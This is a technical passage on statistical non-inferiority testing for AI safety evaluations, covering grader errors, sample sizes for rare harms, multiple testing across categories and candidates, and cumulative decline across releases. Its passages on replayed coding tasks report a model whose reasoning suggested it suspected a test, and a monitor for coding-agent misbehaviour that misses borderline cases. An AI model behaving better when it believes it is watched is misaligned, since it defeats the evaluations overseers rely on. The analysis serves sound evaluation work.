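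Even without deliberate randomness, a model can give different responses when it runs again, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible. Zhang and colleagues note that generating new responses from identical weights can therefore produce an apparent difference. In experiments by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, the original DeepSeek-MoE-16B had a harmful-output rate of 37.5% in its first run and rates 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower in four reruns with the prompts in a different order. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.0005 for one of these reruns, even though the model was the same.

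A baseline run that happens to be worse than average can hide a regression. The version of this model with four active subnetworks instead of six appeared 0.6 points safer than the original's first run but 1.2 points worse than the average of the original's five runs. A developer can reduce this risk by running the predecessor several times and averaging the results.

### How grading errors shrink a difference

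A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. If a model's true harmful-output rate is p, the rate the developer observes is on average

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The second term is the contribution of false positives. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, subtracting the two rates gives

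observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × d

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.98, so the measured difference is 0.78 times the true one. Let the true rates be 5% for the old model and 8.5% for the new one. The true rise of 3.5 points exceeds a 3-point margin, but the measured rates are about 5.9% and 8.6%, a rise of 2.7 points. With enough prompts, the new model would almost certainly pass the non-inferiority test.

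The developer would not notice this from the individual rates, which are both slightly too high. In each count, false positives outnumber missed harmful responses, but they do not restore the lost difference between the rates.

Adding more prompts cannot correct this bias, because the interval narrows around the wrong difference. In small evaluations, grading errors can also make non-inferiority harder to show, because they add disagreements between the models' labels, which widen the interval. For example, if two models were truly harmful on exactly the same 5% of prompts and this grader's errors were independent, the grader would still label the models differently on about 5.3% of prompts.

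If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the developer can divide the upper limit by the multiplier before comparing it with the margin. In the 500-prompt example, Tango's upper 90% limit of 2.76 points becomes 3.54, and the new model no longer passes. In practice, the sensitivity and specificity are estimates, usually from a sample of responses labelled by people, so the final interval should also allow for their uncertainty.

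A grader's sensitivity can vary with the kind of harm. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, an automated monitor for misbehaviour by coding agents caught 97.6% of cases that people had labelled as severity level 3, but only 69% of borderline ones at the same threshold. A monitor like this could miss a regression if the new model's additional harmful outputs were mostly borderline.

### Graders that err more on one model

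The simple multiplier no longer works if the grader treats the models differently. The observed difference then becomes

J × d + p_new × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − p_new) × (change in false-positive rate)

where J is the multiplier for the old model, and each change is the value for the new model minus the value for the old one.

Most responses are harmless, so even a small change in the false-positive rate matters. In the example with a true rise of 3.5 points, reducing that rate from 2% to 1% on the new model alone lowers the observed rise from 2.7 to 1.8 points. If sensitivity on the new model falls from 0.80 to 0.60 instead, the observed rise is 1.0 point. Sensitivity could fall this way if the new model expressed harmful content more subtly.

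Grading errors can also exaggerate a difference between versions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label 587 responses without knowing which version had produced them. Measured against one annotator's labels, Llama Guard 3 had an estimated sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 66.9% on Qwen1.5-MoE. Based on the same labels, removing a subnetwork increased the rate of harmful responses by an estimated 13.6 percentage points. If Llama Guard 3 had the same error rates on both versions, it should have reported a rise of about 8.9 points, but it reported 18.4.

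The reduced model gave more partial answers, which complied with a request but were too vague or incomplete to be useful. The annotators did not count these as harmful, but Llama Guard 3 usually did. Llama Guard 3's false positives rose from 19.2% to 24.0% of prompts, which accounts for the extra 4.8 points. Counting partial answers as harmful in the human labels too gave a rise of 17.0 points, close to the automated result. Much of the apparent error was therefore a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

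Automated graders may also disagree about the size of a change. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models regrade 5,000 responses from their study. Agreement on which responses were harmful was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.40 for one grader and 0.46 for another. Their main findings mostly kept the same direction, which is reassuring when asking whether a model improved, but a non-inferiority test also depends on the size of the difference.

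The lower hate score in the GPT-5.5 card shows how hard such errors can be to correct. OpenAI attributed the apparent rise in the harmful-output rate, from 5.7% to 13.2%, to false positives on requests to translate text, which did not violate its policies. The table still shows the original score, with a note but no corrected figure.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. If the old model had refused to translate the text and the new one complied, the grader's mistake would have counted against only the new model. But some of the old model's 5.7% may have been false positives of the same kind. A fair correction would apply the same rule to both models and then recalculate the difference.

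OpenAI reported similar problems with GPT-5.2. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the apparent harmful-output rate of GPT-5.2 Instant was 12.2%, against 2.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of these failures to grader errors and the rest to a real regression in some cases involving illicit behaviour. It also examined failures on images related to self-harm, found false positives, and concluded that the model met its safety requirements for launch. The card does not give corrected scores for either test.

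Checking surprising failures is sensible, but checking only the new model's failures biases the comparison in that model's favour. Suppose both models have a true harmful-output rate of 5%, and the grader has the sensitivity and specificity used above. The grader then flags 5.9% of each model's outputs as harmful. If the developer removes the false positives from the new model's count alone, that model's rate falls to 4.0%, and it appears 1.9 points safer than an equally harmful predecessor.

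Elsewhere in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that the new model appeared to fabricate facts more often in a test on conversations representative of ordinary use. OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal information was causing false positives, perhaps at different rates for the two models, and said it would investigate further.

The human review by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues offers a better way to check a grader. Annotators labelled both responses to each selected prompt in separate sessions and in random order. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the sample included prompts on which the grader had given the two models' responses different labels and prompts on which it had given them the same label. The same-label prompts matter because a grader that misses harm in both responses, or wrongly flags both, gives them the same label. The review of DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not include such prompts,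 so its estimated rise of 2.5 points relies on the assumption that the models behaved alike wherever the grader gave them the same label.

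## How many prompts are needed when harmful outputs are rare

An acceptable new model can fail a non-inferiority test because the evaluation was too small. Before testing, developers can estimate how many prompts they need from the true rate of harmful outputs they expect and the margin they have chosen. When harmful outputs are rare, they may need hundreds of thousands of prompts.

### The standard formula

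Suppose both models have the same true harmful-output rate p, and each answers its own sample of n prompts. The standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √( 2p(1 − p)/n )

The new model passes if d̂ + z_α·SE is below M, which means that d̂ must be below M − z_α·SE. Because the true difference is zero, d̂ varies around zero. It has an 80% chance of falling below 0.842 standard errors, so we write z_β = 0.842 for 80% power. The test reaches that power when M − z_α·SE equals z_β·SE. Solving for n gives

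n = (z_α + z_β)² · 2p(1 − p)/M²

For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645 and the first factor is about 6.18. The table shows three cases. The last baseline is OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy in ordinary use.

| Baseline rate | Margin | Prompts per model | Expected harmful outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | about 650 | 33 |
| 5% | 1 point | about 5,900 | 294 |
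| 0.056% | 0.02 points | about 173,000 | 97 |

Dividing the margin by three multiplies the number of prompts by nine. The number of harmful outputs needed depends mainly on r, the margin as a share of the baseline. When the baseline is low, each model has to produce about 12.4/r² harmful outputs. The harassment case needs fewer harmful outputs than the case above it because its margin is 36% of the baseline instead of 20%, but it needs far more prompts because GPT-5.5 would produce only one harmful output in about 1,800 responses.

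These figures assume that the new model is exactly as safe as the old one. If its true rate is higher by d, the developer replaces M with M − d and 2p(1 − p) with the sum of the two models' variances. With a 5% baseline and a 3-point margin, the test needs about 3,000 prompts if the new model's true rate is 6.5%, instead of 650 if it is 5%. A stricter plan, with a 2.5% level and 90% power, multiplies the numbers in the table by 1.7. The score test needs slightly more prompts than the formula gives, about 680 instead of 650 when both rates are 5%.

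The same formula covers a test of improvement, where M is zero and d is negative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Public AI safety benchmarks are much smaller. Of the eight in Kaur's simulations, AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, had 22.6% power to detect this fall, and the largest, with 2,100 questions, had 59.3%.

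### When neither model gives a harmful output

If neither model gives a harmful output, the Wald interval has no width, but the score interval still gives a usable limit. The most likely pair of rates that are M apart is then M for the new model and zero for its predecessor, so the standard error is √(M(1 − M)/n). Setting M equal to z standard errors gives an upper limit of

z²/(n + z²)

Newcombe's interval has the same upper limit, as does Tango's paired interval when the models never disagree.

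The new model's responses alone give an exact upper limit for d. If the model's true harmful-output rate is p, the chance that all n responses are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). The predecessor's rate can't be below zero, so d can't exceed p, and the limit of about 3/n also applies to d.

With 1,000 prompts per model, the score limit is 0.27 points and the exact limit is 0.30 points, so both exceed a margin of 0.1 points. The table shows how many harmless responses from each model would be enough to pass at that margin.

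| Method | One-sided 5% test | One-sided 2.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 2,703 | 3,838 |
| Exact, new model alone | 2,995 | 3,688 |

The score test is too lenient in the first column. If the predecessor is never harmful and the new model's harmful-output rate is exactly 0.1%, the new model has a 6.7% chance of passing by giving 2,703 harmless responses. In the second column, the score test is stricter than the exact method.

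The predecessor's responses do not affect any of these limits. This is hard to avoid. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact intervals for rare harms often have a lower limit of zero, and that raising it takes an exceedingly large sample. Until the developer can show that the predecessor sometimes produces harmful outputs, the predecessor's harmful-output rate cannot count in the new model's favor.

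A plan that relies on seeing no harmful outputs can also fail a model whose true rate is well inside the margin. A new model with a true rate of 0.01% has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful output in 2,995 responses. A single harmful output raises the exact limit from 0.10 to about 0.16 percentage points, so the model fails. A plan that allows for one harmful output needs about 4,740 prompts.

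A clean result is also weak evidence that a rare harm has become rarer. Kaur compares true rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on AdvBench's 520 prompts. A model would give no harmful responses 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower rate. With true rates of 1% and 0.5%, those probabilities are 0.5% and 7%, so a clean result is much stronger evidence of the lower rate.

Similar prompts weaken the evidence further. The exact limit for 0 harmful outputs in 520 responses is 0.57% if the responses are independent, but developers often write many prompts from a few templates. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation between responses within a family is 0.1, the limit rises to about 1.2% under a beta-binomial model, which lets the harmful-output rate vary between families.

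In September, OpenAI published results from giving GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and neither model received a 4. The exact upper confidence limit for Astra's rate of severity-4 ratings is about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000 tasks. If the monitor caught only half of the real cases, the limit for the true rate would be twice as high.

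The monitor rated Astra's behaviour 3 or higher on 34 tasks and Sol's on 73. Even if we treat these as independent samples, the 90% interval for the difference has an upper end of about −0.04 points, which is good evidence that Astra received fewer of these flags. The same set of tasks was large enough to show an improvement in one kind of misbehaviour but could only set an upper bound on another.

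### Large evaluations with few harmful outputs

The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the expected number of harmful outputs. Suppose each model answers 100,000 prompts, the predecessor has a true rate of 0.001%, and the margin is 0.003 percentage points. We expect one harmful output from the predecessor and four from a new model exactly at the margin.

In this design, the Wald method wrongly passes the new model about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level, compared with about 4% for the score test. The Wald method passes the new model whenever it gives at most one harmful output, however many the predecessor gives. These figures would be almost the same with 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, because the expected counts would be the same.

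The sample-size formula also becomes unreliable. If the two models are equally safe, it gives 68% power for this design, but the score test's actual power is 47%. A developer who expects fewer than a few dozen harmful outputs per model should calculate the power directly, by adding up the probabilities of all the results that would pass.

### Guarantees that need much more data

Some methods avoid the normal approximation at a high cost in data. One is the Hoeffding test that every proposed update failed in the digit-recognition study by Zhang and colleagues, with about 36 images per digit. Each difference in score could lie anywhere between −1 and +1, and Hoeffding's inequality then sets the allowance for chance at

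√( 2·ln(1/α)/n )

For 36 images and a 5% level, this is 40.8 points. Reducing it to the 3-point margin would take about 6,658 images per digit, or 66,580 for all ten, but the whole public dataset has 1,797.

Even 6,658 images would not give a useful test, because an equally accurate network would pass only about half the time. The number needed for 80% power depends on how often the two networks disagree. If one network is right and the other wrong on 4% of images, the Hoeffding test needs about 7,600 images per digit. The normal approximation for paired data gives an estimate of about 275, but the networks would then disagree on only about 11 images, too few to trust the approximation fully.

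Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialised paired tests may help, but they were right not to change the test after seeing the failures. For pass-or-fail outputs, an exact binomial test makes better use of the data than Hoeffding's inequality and keeps the error guarantee.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI made its harassment estimate by replaying past conversations through the new model, a method that can supply hundreds of thousands of prompts that resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the method's estimates match what happens after release.

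The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026. An automated grader labelled the final response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had improved the method after the model's release.

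It also calculated that an unknown kind of misbehaviour would need a rate of at least 0.00286% for the study to detect it reliably. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of seeing fewer than 10 would be about 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times. A service that gives a billion responses a day would produce 28,600 cases a day at the threshold rate.

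When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in 7. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

The individual errors were sometimes large:

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Predicted, per 100,000 | Observed, per 100,000 |
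|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The harassment error is about 0.027 percentage points, larger than the 0.02-point margin used above. A sample of 173,000 responses would make the estimate precise enough for that margin, but more responses would not remove the bias.

Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, but also to changes in what people asked. The data excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the estimates may not apply to them.

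Comparing two replays, one with each model, should cancel some of the bias. For harassment, the replayed rate fell from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use rose from 56.0 to 63.4. The predicted change was wrong by 8.5 per 100,000, compared with 26.9 for the predicted GPT-5.4 rate. The predicted direction was also wrong, although the increase in real use could have been due to chance.

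OpenAI has since adopted this kind of comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test at the 10% level. Only two changes in disallowed content were significant. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and harmful responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol still met its safety standard. With a margin of 0.02 percentage points, the model would have failed a non-inferiority test for sexual content, because the observed rise was about as large as the margin.

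The July estimate for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000, compared with 56 in the card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed its method and considers the figures not comparable, so they do not show that harassment fell by 85%. The lower estimate still affects how many prompts are needed. With a baseline of 0.0086% and the same margin of 0.02 points, the formula gives about 27,000 prompts per model, which would produce only two or three harmful outputs from each. If the margin stayed at 36% of the baseline, the developer would need about 1.1 million prompts per model.

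The replayed coding tasks had another possible bias. OpenAI found that on 9.6% of tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could look safer than it is. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

### Options when there are too few data

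Adding prompts is the best remedy when the developer can obtain suitable ones. The two samples don't have to be the same size. In the harassment example, if the developer already had 700,000 graded responses from the predecessor, about 99,000 from the new model would be enough. The old responses must come from the same replay method and grader as the new ones, since comparing replayed responses with real ones would bring back the bias described above. The developer should also fix the number of prompts in advance, because adding more until the model passes raises the type I error rate.

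Pairing adds almost no work, but when harms are rare it reduces the number of prompts needed only if both models produce harmful outputs on some of the same prompts. The number needed is about 6.18·s/M², where s is the share of prompts on which exactly one model is harmful. If the harmful outputs never coincide, s is 2p and pairing doesn't reduce the number. If half of each model's harmful outputs are on prompts where the other is also harmful, s falls to p, and the harassment example needs about 87,000 prompts instead of 173,000.

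*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a method that can estimate the probability of a harmful response to a given request with only 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs. The method doesn't reduce the number of different requests a developer has to sample, so it is most useful for measuring how often each model would comply with a fixed list of dangerous requests.

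Harder prompts reduce the number needed much more. On OpenAI's difficult prompts, GPT-5.5's harassment rate was 17.8%, and ruling out a relative increase of 36% from that baseline takes about 450 prompts per model. This smaller number is enough only if the rate would change by the same factor in ordinary use, and there is evidence against this. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both gave no harmful responses to OpenAI's difficult prompts on extremism, yet Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between the two models, although the first figure must rest on very few cases.

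Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts does not bound the harmful-output rate in ordinary use without an assumption linking the two, because the harm may occur on requests that the test rarely includes. Hard prompts are therefore useful as an additional test of resistance to misuse, with its own non-inferiority margin, but they are a poor substitute for ordinary conversations.

Loosening the margin is the easiest option but the hardest to defend. Doubling it to 0.04 percentage points would cut the number of prompts for the harassment example to about 43,000, but it would allow the harmful-output rate to rise from 0.056% to 0.096%. A developer who can't run enough prompts should keep the original margin and publish the upper limit that the data support.

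If none of these options provides enough evidence, the developer can keep the old model, as Zhang and colleagues require after a failed test. This is reasonable when more data would settle the question within weeks, but much less so for the rarest harms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. With a margin of 36% of the baseline, a non-inferiority test in that range would need about 10 million to 100 billion responses per model. Always keeping the old model when evidence is insufficient would then block every release, including safer ones. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on evidence other than clean test results.

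## Many categories, many candidates and successive releases

The tests described so far compare one new model with one predecessor on a single harmful-output rate. A real release usually involves several categories of harm, often several candidate models, and a predecessor that was once a new release. Requiring a model to pass in more categories makes it less likely that a bad model will pass, while testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will. Over a long series of releases, models can become much worse even if every test gives the right answer.

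### Passing in every category

A developer that will release a model only if it is non-inferior in every category of harm can test each category at the full 5% level, as in the simulated release rules discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues prove this with the standard intersection–union argument. Let d_s be the risk difference in category s, M_s its margin, and p_s a valid p-value for the hypothesis that d_s is M_s or more. The developer releases the model only if every p_s is at most 0.05.

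1. If the model is unacceptable, at least one category has a difference at or above its margin. Call it category b.
2. The developer cannot release the model unless p_b is at most 0.05.
3. The null hypothesis for category b is true, so this happens with a probability of at most 5%.
4. The other categories can only block the release, so they cannot raise this probability.

The categories don't have to be independent, and their margins can differ. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 dependent categories by using the same random numbers in every category for half or all of the examples. The harmful model still passed less than 5% of the time.

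Requiring a model to pass every test reduces power, because an acceptable model can fail any of them by chance. In the table below, both models have a true harmful-output rate of 5% in every category, the margin is 3 percentage points, and results in different categories are independent.

| Categories | Chance of passing all, with 1,000 prompts per category | Prompts per category for an 80% chance |
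|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 650 |
| 9 | 49% | 1,380 |
| 32 | 8% | 1,780 |

The number of prompts needed per category grows slowly as categories are added, but 32 categories of 1,780 prompts come to about 57,000 prompts per model. The loss of power is smaller if results in different categories tend to rise and fall together. An unnecessary correction for multiple testing would make the loss much larger. With nine categories of 1,000 prompts, dividing the 5% level by nine would reduce the chance of passing from 49% to about 4%.

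Requiring that no observed rate rises would be even less reasonable. If rises and falls are equally likely and independent, an equally safe model shows no rise in any of the nine categories only about once in 500 evaluations, and it shows six or more rises about a quarter of the time. The number of rises in the GPT-5.5 card, six, is therefore not alarming, although the size of the rise in extremism might be.

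A developer can also test the overall rate. A model that is 2.9 points worse in all nine categories is within every 3-point margin, but few developers would want to release it. The overall test uses nine times as many prompts as each category's test, so with a 1-point margin it has the same 92% power as a category's test with a 3-point margin. It is a tenth requirement for release, so it also needs no correction for multiple testing.

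The argument applies to the release decision but not to every interval the developer publishes. Each of nine upper limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 45%. A customer who looks for the category with the most reassuring limit needs intervals that allow for this.

### Choosing among several candidates

The developer needs a correction when it tests several candidates and may release any that passes. The candidates might be checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) or versions with different safety training. Each bad candidate could pass by luck, so testing more of them raises the chance that at least one does. If 20 candidates are exactly at the margin and their test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

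Zhang and colleagues simulated searches through as many as 100 candidates, testing each on 2,048 examples. Every candidate lost 0.0205 on average, just beyond the margin of 0.02, so any release was a mistake. With 100 candidates and no correction, 97.5% of searches released a harmful model, as expected if each candidate had about a 3.6% chance of passing. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

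The uncorrected figure is close to a worst case, because the candidates were barely outside the margin and their results were independent. Checkpoints from the same training run probably make many of the same mistakes, so a real search would have fewer separate chances of a lucky pass. A developer can't easily know how many fewer, but there are three ways to keep the type I error at 5% however closely the candidates are related:

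- Divide the 5% level among the candidates. The chance of releasing a bad one is at most the sum of their levels. With 100 candidates, each gets 0.05%, and a given candidate needs about 2.8 times as many prompts for the same power.
- Rank the candidates on separate development prompts, then test them in that order at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. No bad candidate can pass unless the first bad one in the order does, and that has a probability of at most 5%.
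- Choose one candidate on development prompts and test only that one, at the full 5% level, on new prompts.

Testing candidates in a fixed order is at least as likely to produce a release as testing only the first one, because the first test is the same. If the first candidate passes, the developer can continue testing and choose the most useful of the models that pass, though this requires a larger evaluation.

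Testing more categories does not require a larger correction for multiple candidates. With five candidates and nine categories, a developer who divides a 5% level among the candidates tests each one at 1% in every category, instead of dividing 5% by 45.

Repairing a failed model and retesting it on the same prompts is also a search. Zhang and colleagues treat the repaired model as a new attempt, which needs new data or a sequence of tests planned in advance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their repair on new requests.

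### How tolerated losses add up

Suppose a developer always compares a new release with its immediate predecessor, using a 1-point margin. If each of six releases is truly 0.9 points worse than the one before, all six are within the margin, and declaring them non-inferior is correct. But the differences add up:

p₆ − p₀ = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆ = 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 points

A harmful-output rate of 5% would have risen to 10.4%. With a relative margin the increases compound, so six successive increases of just under 20% would almost triple the rate.

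Six successive releases with losses this close to the margin are unlikely to all pass evaluations of ordinary size. With 5,900 prompts per model, an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing, a model that is 0.5 points worse has about a one-in-three chance, and one that is 0.9 points worse has only about an 8% chance. Larger evaluations do not prevent the decline. With a million prompts per model, a model that is 0.9 points worse passes about 93% of the time, as it should under a 1-point margin. With smaller evaluations, a developer who keeps submitting new versions until one passes can produce the same decline.

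OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card may show small increases adding up across releases. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the harmful-output rate was 6.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 6.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 7.5% for GPT-5.5. Each observed rise is less than 1 percentage point, but they total 1.5 points. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence from medical software

Statisticians who work on drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it could also happen to diagnostic software. The FDA had proposed letting companies update such software under a plan approved in advance, without a separate review of each change.

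The team simulated a company that proposes a new version at regular intervals. Each version classified patients as ill or healthy. To be an acceptable replacement, a new version had to be better in either sensitivity or specificity and at most 5 points worse in the other.

In the first simulation, each of 200 proposals was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average specificity of the final version over 50 runs. Sensitivity was within half a point of that average in every case.

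| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with all approved versions (BAC) | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| The same, with a renewable error budget (BABR) | 78.2% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, performance fell by about 7 points over roughly nine updates when each update was compared with the latest version. Feng and colleagues designed this simulation to produce bio-creep, so it shows that the decline is possible but not how often it would happen. In the second simulation, the same policy did slightly better than any other.

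Comparing proposals with the first version had the opposite weakness. In the second simulation the first version was poor, so a proposal could pass even if it was much worse than the version in use. This policy approved about 42 updates and averaged 6.3 bad approvals in its worst 15-step window.

The last two policies did well in both simulations. BAC ("bad approval count") limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window to a chosen figure, here 0.2. BABR allows more errors when the company has made real progress. It restores part of the error budget when a version proves superior to an earlier benchmark.

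BAC and BABR are both slower to approve improvements. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, specificity averaged 75.3% over the whole run with BAC and 75.7% with BABR, compared with 77.0% for the latest-version policy and 79.0% for approving everything. The paper's text also reports a 4% gap between the final versions under BABR and the latest-version policy, but its results table shows no gap.

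A more serious weakness is that the guarantees assume a stable population of patients. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC ended at 63.2%, while keeping the first version would have given 77.2%. Chatbots could face the same problem, since users' requests and the methods for getting around safety training both change.

The journal version of the paper appeared with two critical responses, both titled *Discussion on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software”*, one by Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021), statisticians and engineers at the FDA, and the other by Rose (2021). Both raised difficulties in real-world settings. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), Feng and colleagues agreed that their work needed substantial extensions to show whether such policies would be safe in practice. They also noted that bio-creep had occurred even though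 their data were representative and stable, which suggests that harder conditions would not remove the problem.

Feng then joined the four FDA discussants in a project on two of the open questions. According to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, the project covers software whose performance decays as medical practice changes, and the reuse of one benchmark dataset to test successive updates. Benchmark reuse also affects AI developers, because a set of prompts gives weaker evidence once they have used its results to improve the next model.

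In medicine, frequent updating was still mostly a plan in 2022. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a review from that year, reports that companies and hospitals had generally updated clinical prediction models only once, when a need arose. AI developers release new models much more often. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. At that pace, six releases would take about a year.

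### Ways to limit the total loss

One remedy is to compare every release with the same reference model. A model that correctly passes is then worse than the reference by less than the margin, however many releases there are. Another is to set a limit on the total rise in harmful outputs and divide it among the planned releases. The table compares these remedies for six releases and a starting harmful-output rate of 5%. With the numbers of prompts shown, a model that is as safe as the one it is compared with has an 80% chance of passing at the 5% significance level.

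| Rule | Limit on the total rise | Prompts per model at each release |
|---|---|---|
| 1-point margin against the latest release | 6 points | 5,900 |
| 2-point budget, divided equally | 2 points | 53,000 |
| 2-point margin against a fixed reference | 2 points | 1,470 |

Testing against the fixed reference takes far fewer prompts than using the divided budget because it tests the total rise directly. The advantage shrinks as releases use up the margin. If the current model is already 1 point worse than the reference, testing a successor that is as safe as the current model takes about 6,400 prompts.

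A fixed reference can become too easy to match. GPT-5.5 had a higher harmful-output rate than GPT-5.1 Thinking in two categories, but a higher rate than GPT-5.4 Thinking in six. A developer who still used GPT-5.1 Thinking as the reference could lose most of the later improvements without failing a test.

A third remedy is to require a proven improvement periodically, for example at every sixth release. This works only if the developer compares the model with a good earlier release. If five releases are each 0.9 points worse than the last and the sixth is 0.1 points better than the fifth, the sixth passes a test of superiority over its predecessor but is still 4.4 points worse than the original. Showing a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 5,300 prompts per model, which is feasible. When the harmful-output rate is near zero, however, this rule has the same problem as a zero margin.

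The best rule for most developers is probably to require each release to pass tests against both its immediate predecessor and the safest earlier release. By the intersection–union argument, each test can use the full 5% level. In the example where each release loses 0.9 points, the second release would be 1.8 points worse than the original model and should fail. A later model should replace the safest earlier release as the comparator only when it proves superior, because a model may have the lowest observed rate by chance.

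None of these rules stops type I errors from accumulating. Six tests at the 5% level could give up to a 30% chance of at least one false declaration of non-inferiority. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the error level among the releases in advance. Keeping the total at 5% over six releases allows about 0.83% for each, which increases the number of prompts needed by about 70%. No fixed level per release can keep the total below 5% forever, and Feng and colleagues concede that their policies cannot provide indefinite control without giving up many improvements. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between.

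### Why the reference has to run again

A developer cannot measure the total change by adding up the differences in successive system cards. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models and warns that these scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. If an update had made GPT-5.4 less safe after its release, the comparison in the GPT-5.5 card would leave out that decline.

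The tests also change between releases. Before it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one that uses multi-turn conversations. For the GPT-5.5 card, it removed two image tests and recalculated older models' scores on a health benchmark. It also stopped using two tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals its behaviour, partly because of grading problems.

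These changes may all be improvements, and a developer should not have to keep a bad test for the sake of continuity. But the reference, like any predecessor, then has to be run through the current evaluation, so the developer needs to keep an exact copy of it, including its system prompt and other settings. If only the grader has changed, regrading stored responses is enough.

The choice of prompts can also bias the comparison. If some of the failures that led OpenAI to select its difficult prompts were due to chance, the models used for the selection will look worse on those prompts than they are, and an equally safe new model will appear to be an improvement. New prompts that the developer selects without looking at either model's answers avoid this bias and also solve the problem of reusing a benchmark.

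### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

European rules already contain a comparison of this kind. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. Its safety chapter, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each of these risks, a developer can classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

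With this classification, the developer can skip independent external evaluations of that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the classification covers every risk the developer has identified, the developer also no longer has to update its report to the EU's AI Office every six months.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report that the AI Office has received. The developer must also know the model well, which the code assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The text does not require the most recent or the safest eligible model, so a developer with several could choose the one that is easiest to match.

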